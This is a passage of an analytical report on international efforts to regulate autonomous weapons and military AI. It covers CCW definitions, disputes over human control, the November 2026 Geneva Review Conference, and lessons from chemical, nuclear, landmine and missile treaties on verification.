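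Suppose an army links a coastal radar, two surveillance drones, a program that ranks possible targets and several missile launchers. In the first attack, a drone finds a ship, the program ranks it and the nearest launcher fires. In the next attack, the radar finds the ship and a different launcher fires. Nobody can say in advance which components make up "the weapon", because the combination changes with the circumstances.

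Under the older wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not count. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser and might cover the station. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase had the same meaning and only avoided terms that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts this.

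The word "capable" broadens the definition further. Read literally, the definition could cover a radar that has never guided a missile but is able to. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, so they might have to review radars and data-processing software as well. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but doubts that the group intended it.

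The broad definition does little harm while the text is not binding. But if a treaty banned the transfer of certain autonomous weapons, a company that exported an ordinary radar might be exporting part of a banned weapon. A narrow definition would create a loophole, because an army could buy the sensors, software and launchers separately and claim that none of them was an autonomous weapon. Negotiators could avoid both problems by keeping the broad definition, which covers the whole network, and applying the bans only to the people who assemble or operate that network.

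Under a capability test, the characterisation seems to cover the network even when officers approve every shot, if the software could launch a missile by itself. That makes the rule easier to apply, since nobody has to prove which setting the officers used. It also covers many existing air-defence systems that have an automatic mode. Those systems would not be illegal, but they would be subject to whatever restrictions states adopted.

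### When a person has to decide

Almost every government in the talks accepts that people should control autonomous weapons in some way. They disagree about how close to the attack a person's decision has to be.

Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that control is meaningful only if someone exercises it at the time of the attack. Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy any military vehicle that crosses a bridge during the next twelve hours. The road is empty at dawn, but by noon refugees are walking among the lorries. Whether an attack at noon would cause excessive harm to civilians depends on who is on the road then, which the officer did not know when sending the drone.

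Turkey takes the opposite view. It told the expert group that human judgement and control need not be constant and direct in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has authorised. Commanders already make some decisions well in advance, as when they launch a cruise missile that takes an hour to arrive. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with the law but wants each state to choose the form that control takes.

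The disagreement is largely about how much time and space one decision may cover, since an hour's flight towards a known building leaves much less to chance than a day's search across a province. The December draft sensibly recommended limiting a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, area and number of attacks, and having a way to deactivate it in time. It also advised states to restrict these weapons to military objects, which was close to the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people but was only a recommendation. After the September session, Panama regretted that the report lacked measures on how to apply judgement and control in practice.

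The change in word order may also matter, because "human judgement and control" requires both to be human, while under "control and human judgement" a government could argue that software may exercise some of the control. Italy's summary was that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", and a commander who set a drone's limits the day before could claim to control it indirectly.

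### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty came to Geneva with several plans. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a one-year deadline. The chair of the committee handling the subject proposed a slower plan, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority supported it.

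The alternative was to continue the discussions. India wanted the expert group to keep deliberating and to compare how states put the agreed elements into practice. The United States suggested a mandate of several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Brazil had said in September that merely continuing the discussions would be unacceptable.

The conference opened in disarray on Monday 16 November because Russia blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around every operative part of the 2028 proposal. Somebody had proposed changing "negotiate" to "consider and formulate", which would have repeated the 2023 mandate. "Instrument or instruments" had also appeared as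 an alternative to "protocol".

On Friday afternoon a new text called for a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law and add new rules "where appropriate". Hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. During the night, supporters of a treaty made one concession after another:

- They replaced the framework protocol with an ordinary protocol.
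- They then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
- Next they dropped the presumption.
- At about two in the morning they considered a text to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left its legal force undecided.

Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone from the text. The conference finished just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

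The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. JURIST reports that the group has to draft the substantive provisions and recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The committee chair's proposal had the same timetable, but it also promised supporters a treaty.

The difference between "negotiate" and "elaborate" is partly symbolic, since delegates will have to bargain over the text either way. But a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that the result should be a treaty, leaving opponents to argue about its contents. Now they can also object to having a treaty at all, and can do so again in 2028. They can also argue that the group has no instructions to write prohibitions or restrictions, because the mandate doesn't mention them.

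Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the result could be seen as a glass half full or half empty.

### Who resisted binding rules

News reports disagree about who was responsible for the failure. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia, as does the Guardian account summarised by Bot Mutiny. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), published the day before the talks ended, also names Russia. JURIST blames both Russia and the United States, and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes both as reluctant. The Associated Press reports that activists accused both countries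 but complained mainly about Russia.

The accounts of which countries objected are compatible if they describe different stages. Before the conference, the Guardian reported that Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed a timetable for binding rules. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, writes that Russia and the United States weakened the text in both September and November. But in the account of the last few hours, only Russia objects. Delegates also murmured that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

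Under a consensus rule, a state that dislikes a proposal can stay silent while another state blocks it. The American delegation might have blocked the two o'clock text if Russia had not, or might have accepted it because it left the question of legal force open. Good evidence shows that Russia stopped that text and that the United States had earlier helped weaken the mandate, but it does not show that the United States would have accepted a treaty if Russia had given way.

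Russia has the clearest position among the opponents. It says existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, sees no convincing case for further restrictions, and wants the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States prefers voluntary norms and would leave controls to each state. It has also done more than Russia to develop the technical content. American diplomats praised the characterisation and suggested that governments regularly compare how they apply the law.

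Turkey opposes a binding agreement as firmly as Russia does, though it joined the consensus in September. The United Kingdom has argued that existing law is sufficient and did not back the Irish-led call. But British diplomats welcomed the September report and wanted a new mandate that could win broad support, so they have been less obstructive than their legal position might suggest.

China's position is harder to classify. At the September meeting it supported further development of rules under the CCW and a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In 2022 it had proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal systems that operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and evolve through their own learning. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all of those features, so China could support such a ban and continue to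 develop nearly every weapon it was likely to use.

Austria and Brazil want a binding protocol with prohibitions and restrictions. Austria argued that another discussion mandate would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Brazil thinks the CCW offers the best path to meaningful rules, but has warned that states cannot postpone them indefinitely.

### Whether the law already covers these weapons

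Opponents of a treaty are right that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those invented after states wrote the rules. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowd is as responsible as one who fires artillery into it. Even the December draft, which many treaty supporters liked, affirmed that the law applies regardless of technology and that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines.

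Supporters reply that the rules depend on a person looking at a scene and judging it, but do not specify how much of that judgement software may replace. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" if every government decides this alone. One army might let a drone search for targets for an hour and another for a week, and both could claim to obey the same law. A treaty could set common limits, much as traffic law sets a speed limit in addition to the general duty to drive carefully.

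The September report provides some evidence for the supporters' position. If existing law were clear, states could easily have written down what it requires. Instead they removed a ban that Brazil considered part of existing law, and Turkey disputed which of the report's rules applied to it. Some delegations may have resisted clear wording only because they feared it would lead to a treaty. Either way, states agree that the law applies but still disagree about what it forbids.

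Opponents also argue that autonomy could protect civilians. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons can significantly reduce the harm that attacks cause. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because an army can accept losing it. Better sensors might also identify a military vehicle more reliably than a tired operator watching a poor video feed.

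This is a strong argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the two-tier plan would allow an accurate weapon under conditions meant to keep it accurate. The argument would count against the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people if machines ever became better than soldiers at recognising who is a lawful target.

Civilian harm also depends on how many attacks an army makes. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks and hits civilians by mistake in 40 of them, or 4 per cent. If autonomous drones halve the error rate but are so cheap that the army makes 3,000 attacks, it will hit civilians in 60. Software errors also repeat across every copy of a weapon, whereas other soldiers do not usually repeat one soldier's mistake. Nobody has published the battlefield data that would show whether better accuracy outweighs these effects, and the armies that have such data have little reason to release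 it.

The last main objection is that states can't yet define what they would be banning. India argued that emerging technologies change quickly and that governments should avoid stigmatising them. Singapore, which hopes for binding rules eventually, warned against a premature treaty that the states with the most advanced weapons would not join.

That objection is weaker than it was before September, because 128 states now have a characterisation that none of them blocked, and the United States itself called it flexible and clear. Sari's network shows that difficult cases remain. But negotiators normally settle such cases during the talks, and if states wait, armies will be less willing to give up weapons they have already bought. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army used them widely.

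### Declarations and military AI summits

Several governments that oppose a treaty have supported political declarations instead. In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. Under the declaration, states should keep military AI systems within the law, test them thoroughly and train the people who use them. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons. Political declarations can cover military uses of AI that the CCW talks do not, such as planning and intelligence analysis.

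The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in February 2023. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. China declined to endorse a more detailed document at the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, hosted by Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

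Declarations are supposed to be easier to accept than treaties because they create no legal duties, so the falling number of signatures is a poor sign for binding rules. It also weakens the claim that voluntary norms are a realistic substitute. If the leading military powers will not sign even a declaration, they must object to more than legal duties.

States could still combine the two approaches. Switzerland wants a treaty but has said it is open to a single agreement with legally binding and politically binding parts. In such an agreement, states could prohibit the weapons that almost everyone considers unlawful and put the disputed details of human control into voluntary guidance. The expert group's new mandate is broad enough to allow this, but Russia or any other party could block the agreement in 2028.

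## What earlier weapons treaties show

The drafters of an agreement on autonomous weapons can learn from more than a century of attempts to ban weapons. States have kept some of these bans for decades and broken or abandoned others.

| Treaty | What it bans or limits | Members | Checks | Response to violations | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making and keeping biological weapons | Nearly 190 states | No inspections | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Large secret Soviet programme |
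| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | 193 states | Declarations and inspections | Suspension of rights, referral to the UN | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria hid weapons and used them |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | About 190 states, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Declarations and inspections | Report to the Security Council | Nine states have the bomb; North Korea left |
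| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Over 100 states, including the US, Russia and China | None | No set procedure | No army has fielded them |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Anti-personnel landmines | About 160 states, but not the US, Russia or China | Annual reports | Requests for explanation, fact-finding missions | Over 53 million mines destroyed; five European states left |
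| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Most cluster munitions | About 110 states, but not the US, Russia or China | Annual reports | Requests for explanation | No known use by members as of 2022; Lithuania left |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US and Soviet Union, later Russia | Inspections and satellites | Talks, then withdrawal | Collapsed in 2019 |
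| New START (2010) | More than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | US and Russia | Inspections, shared data and satellites | Talks, then suspension | Expired in February 2026 |

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that appeared civilian. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

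States spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare its weapons, the plants that made them and its industrial production of certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declarations on site, as OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections* explains. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). Ouvry (2026), a French maker of protective equipment, puts the total at more than 72,000 tonnes.

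A party that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, whether declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what the inspectors see, but it must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

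No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requested one might have to reveal secret intelligence, and its rival could demand an inspection in return. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under international pressure, after a nerve-agent attack killed hundreds of people. Inspectors verified the destruction of the stockpile it declared. The OPCW later blamed Syrian forces for sarin attacks in 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that the government must have either hidden some of its sarin or made more.

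*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection after an attack in Douma in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would have tested the procedure and might have produced evidence that neutral states accepted. But Syria could have moved the weapons first, and an inspection report would not have stopped the next attack. According to al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020), the convention has no real means of enforcement because it is largely based on the assumption that states willing to join will also comply. In 2021 the parties to the convention suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

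The Chemical Weapons Convention has been very good at destroying weapons that states admit to having, but much less good at finding hidden ones. In Syria, inspectors found hidden weapons only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor began to cooperate. OPCW (2026) reported that inspectors still had to postpone a visit to one military base in 2025 because nobody could guarantee their safety, and that they reached it in January 2026. In May they announced that they had found dozens of undeclared munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By August they had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

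### How nuclear inspectors test a declaration

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have nuclear weapons. Its other members must accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs. Inspectors must establish whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning the declared nuclear material is where the state says it is, and complete, meaning the state has no undeclared material.

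They test correctness much as auditors check a warehouse:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant, which inspectors compare with the building.
2. Plant operators record all the material they receive, ship and hold, and the state reports the figures.
3. Inspectors count the items and pick some at random to weigh and measure. Detectors identify uranium and plutonium by their radiation, and laboratories analyse small samples.
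4. Inspectors calculate how much material the plant should have and compare that with what they measured.
5. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anybody has opened a container.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 519 kg, measurement error could explain the missing kilogram. A gap of 10 kg would be alarming, because the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. But at a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such a plant therefore depend heavily on cameras and seals.

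Accounting for nuclear material at declared plants cannot reveal a secret plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large nuclear bomb programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept, to make such programmes easier to find. States under the protocol also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and related research. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They wipe surfaces with cloths to collect the tiny particles that enrichment leaves, which laboratories can identify years later. Analysts then compare the state's declaration with these results, satellite images, trade records and intelligence from other governments.

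North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but other governments could not agree on an effective response.

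*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each. Earlier, weaker systems had failed significantly. This is encouraging, but the known failures would not include undetected cheating, and the states most likely to cheat can decline the Additional Protocol, which gives international nuclear inspectors broader access.

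The NPT has done better than most people expected. In the 1960s, many forecast that 25 to 30 states would have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but nine have them today. Safeguards explain only part of this, because bombs are also hard to build and American promises of protection gave several allies less reason to build them.

### Bans that states negotiated outside the consensus forums

The CCW's first rules on landmines, from 1980, restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them. Armies could lay mines near towns, for example, if they marked or fenced the minefield. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) calls rules of this kind "a miserable failure". By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

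Only 14 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines at a 1995 conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and they could not get one there because decisions required consensus. They began planning separately with a coalition of campaign groups. In October 1996, Canada hosted 75 states in Ottawa and challenged them to return the following year to conclude a treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Many of the same campaigners then pushed for a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 94 states signed one in Oslo in 2008. Bruun and colleagues mention both treaties as models for moving the autonomous weapons talks out of the CCW.

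A treaty can influence states that have not joined it. In 2014 the United States, which had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But in 2024 it agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty. The same strategy achieved less with nuclear weapons. A UN conference adopted a treaty banning them in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

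The Oslo treaty combines a simple rule with complicated exceptions. Members promise never to use cluster munitions "under any circumstances", but the definition excludes certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kg, detect and engage a single target, and be able to destroy or deactivate itself. Australia had insisted on an exception that would let it keep an artillery shell containing two anti-tank submunitions. To protect civilians from unexploded bombs, the drafters favoured weapons that find their own targets. Many of the same governments now want to restrict such weapons.

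Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines look more useful to its neighbours. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, as Ouvry notes. These governments followed the treaties' withdrawal rules and did not have to prove that anyone had violated them. Russia had never joined either treaty, so they had accepted limits that Russia had not. If Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would be in the same position.

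### The end of the missile treaties

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles, destroying almost 2,700. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the missiles apart without opening them. The two types carried different numbers of warheads, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons.

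In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by testing a banned missile, but the United States did not withdraw until 2019. That delay fits a complaint by NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. But an earlier withdrawal would have freed Russia to deploy the missiles openly. Analysts in War on the Rocks argue that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that rivals have reached agreements even in tense periods.

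New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The technical checks had worked until political disputes interfered, so better checks would probably not have saved the treaty. Negotiators of any successor would also have to deal with China's growing arsenal.

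Uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can also make agreements between adversaries possible, according to *Enemies in Agreement*, a New Books Network summary of a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman.

### Military value, clarity and verifiability

Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether arms control succeeds depends on how much states want it and how practicable it is. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but states that have them rarely give them up because nothing else serves the same purpose.

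For a ban to be practicable, states need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, and they must be able to obey the rule in war. They also need a way to check whether others are obeying it, though this can be ordinary intelligence work instead of formal inspections. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

The blinding laser protocol did well on most of these points. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and it has no inspectors. Armies can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy for a short time, so they gave up little.

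Rules on submarine warfare largely failed. Between the world wars, states agreed that a submarine must warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. But following the rule meant surfacing, which made the submarine easy to ram or shoot, and the merchant ship could radio its position to the enemy's navy. Germany began to abandon the rule within weeks of the start of the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

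Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any agreement. The main restraint was the fear that an enemy would respond in kind. If this is right, diplomats may be focusing too much on whether an instrument on autonomous weapons is binding, a question they left open in November 2026, and too little on whether its rules are clear.

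This explanation has so many factors that it can account for almost any result after the fact. "Horribleness" is particularly hard to measure. Expanding bullets, for example, are banned in war, yet police use them because they stop an attacker quickly and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The factors are still useful for comparing proposed AI bans, provided nobody treats them as a formula.

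A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons meets most of the conditions that helped earlier weapons treaties work. The rule is fairly clear, only nine states need to agree, and their leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves anyway. That partly makes up for the ban's main weakness: no adversary can see inside a nuclear command system.

Autonomous weapons are harder to control by treaty. The scope of a ban on those that target people would be reasonably clear, but cheap drones that can hunt soldiers have great military value and many countries can make them. The other half of the plan would restrict where and for how long armies may use permitted weapons, much like the rules that failed for mines and submarines. Drafters could make these restrictions more likely to work by turning some of them into design requirements, such as a timer that shuts a weapon down after an hour. An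 army would then have to modify its weapons to break the rule, instead of just giving a different order.

A numerical ceiling on training compute would be clear, and at first only a few states would need to agree to it. But it would restrict a technology governments expect to be useful for almost everything. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to industrialise. A limit on only the largest training runs is much narrower, though it would still cover the systems governments want most.

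### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that many arms control deals are impossible because inspectors who can look everywhere for cheating also learn things that would help their government win a war. This trade-off helps explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though a deal could give them the same balance of power for less money. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain it, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look everywhere.

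In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the deal deters cheating if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance or withdraw as punishment. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is what the cheat gives up to make the attempt.

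More decisive weapons need closer monitoring. Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 20 and k is 1. If success is worth 60, the temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5, and a 17 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If success is worth 120, the temptation is 11 and the chance of detection has to be 50 per cent to deter cheating.

But closer monitoring also gives the monitoring state a greater advantage if it decides to attack. A deal is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the state being watched, and sometimes no such level exists.

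Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed earlier programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed inspectors even after it suspended its weapons programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

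The trade-off also explains why the great powers limited battleships between the wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required visits. Britain opposed such visits partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The Soviet Union and the United States both feared "anytime, anywhere" inspections during the first INF talks. They agreed later, after negotiators had designed narrower checks, including a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

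These cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them and had much less access to internal Soviet documents than to Western ones. The theory also explains little about why a working agreement ends. Both sides had accepted New START's inspections for years before Russia suspended the treaty.

For AI, the theory suggests that states should limit things they can see from outside. A very large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build, and satellites can photograph it. Checking a limit on the number or size of data centres might therefore take few inspections. Inspectors would need much more access to check a limit on what people do inside them, and might then see the weights of a company's best model or military work running on the same chips.

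The problem is worse for autonomous weapons. To confirm that a drone could not target people, an inspector would need to examine its software. But an enemy who knew how the drone recognised tanks could learn to disguise them. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a neutral third party that reports only whether a state has complied. This would help only if both sides trusted the third party to keep spies out, which the inspectors in Iraq had failed to do.

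Arms control is harder when a technology also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects the chances of arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that controls work best when a technology's military form is easy to distinguish and the technology is not integrated into the wider economy. By that standard, general controls on AI are unlikely to succeed.

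The same paper is more optimistic about a ban on superintelligence, because it argues that a race to build it would be self-defeating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G would be small or even negative for a government that accepted this, so imperfect checks could be enough. In earlier arms races, by contrast, a secret weapon normally gave its owner an advantage. This argument, like others that cheating on such a ban would be irrational, works only on leaders who accept its premise.

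### How far the nuclear, chemical and biological comparisons hold

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually begin with the fact that uranium is scarce and physical. Nuclear safeguards work because the material does not multiply in storage or vanish, so a kilogram missing from one plant must be somewhere else. But if somebody copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was and the inspector's accounts show no gap.

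Model weights are more like bacteria, because a thief who takes one sample can make unlimited copies. That makes the Biological Weapons Convention the more worrying precedent. Its members had no right to inspect each other and no material they could usefully count, and they missed most of an enormous Soviet programme for well over a decade.

The chips that train models are more like uranium, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on checking projects that use thousands of chips for months. Chip inspectors might even have an advantage over nuclear inspectors, since a state that hides 8 kg of plutonium may have a bomb but could not train a leading model with eight hidden chips. But chips improve every year, so the number worth hiding falls, and running a stolen model takes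 far fewer chips than training one.

Wide civilian use is a less serious objection than it first appears, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has dealt with a similar problem for almost thirty years. Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War and now purifies drinking water. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, allows industry to use them in suitable quantities, and sends inspectors to ordinary chemical plants. This is the best precedent for a use ban on AI, but it has limits. A factory generally needs new equipment and ingredients to switch from fertiliser to nerve gas, while a drone may need only a software update after an inspection to be put to a banned use.

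The NPT is another useful precedent. It promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. A treaty on AI could offer poorer countries access to advanced models or chips. This might attract states that will never build a leading system, but not those that already have one.

Companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that companies may undervalue national interests as they pursue an advantage. A treaty can still bind companies through domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make its prohibitions binding on people and businesses, and American chemical manufacturers helped design its inspections and supported its ratification. But they had little to lose, because nerve gas was not an important part of their business. Most AI companies could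 probably accept a ban on social scoring for a similar reason. A ceiling on training would restrict their main product, so they would have much more reason to fight it.

Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a very long time given how quickly AI changes. Such delays do more harm when a ban is worded in narrow technical terms. In 1899 states banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans last longer when they focus on a weapon's intended use, as the blinding laser protocol does. But intentions are harder to check than numbers, and a model trained for many purposes may not have a single intended use.

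## Checking bans on weapons and other uses

A ban on a use of AI is harder to check than a limit on missiles or plutonium, which inspectors can count or weigh, because it may forbid only a software setting. The hardware is usually lawful, and a forbidden attack can cause the same damage as a permitted one. A US government commission concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, agrees that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself, but argues that states could prove afterwards that a person ordered each attack.

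### Two drones that look the same

Suppose an army owns two armed drones with identical hardware, and both search for armoured vehicles using the same image-recognition model. Drone A sends a picture to an operator and waits for permission to strike. Drone B strikes as soon as the model's confidence score reaches 90 per cent. The difference could be one line in a settings file, so a technician could turn Drone A into Drone B in minutes.

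Inspectors have to prove different things depending on the ban. If a treaty bans the capability to attack autonomously, a drone with an unused autonomous mode in its memory still violates it, so inspectors must show that no such mode exists. If the treaty bans only the use of that capability, they must find out who or what made the decision in a particular attack.

The airframe shows how far a drone can fly, how long it can stay up and what it carries. A drone with no radio or cable could not receive an operator's permission, which would be strong evidence of autonomy, but both of these drones have radios. They also have fast computers, which the owner can say are for navigation. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries already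 own armed drones.

The code is more informative. Inspectors who read all of it might find the step where Drone A waits for permission, though they would also have to confirm that the drone was running that code. They would learn much less from the image-recognition model. Missile inspectors could rely on radiation measurements that any trained expert could repeat, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for interpreting AI models do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

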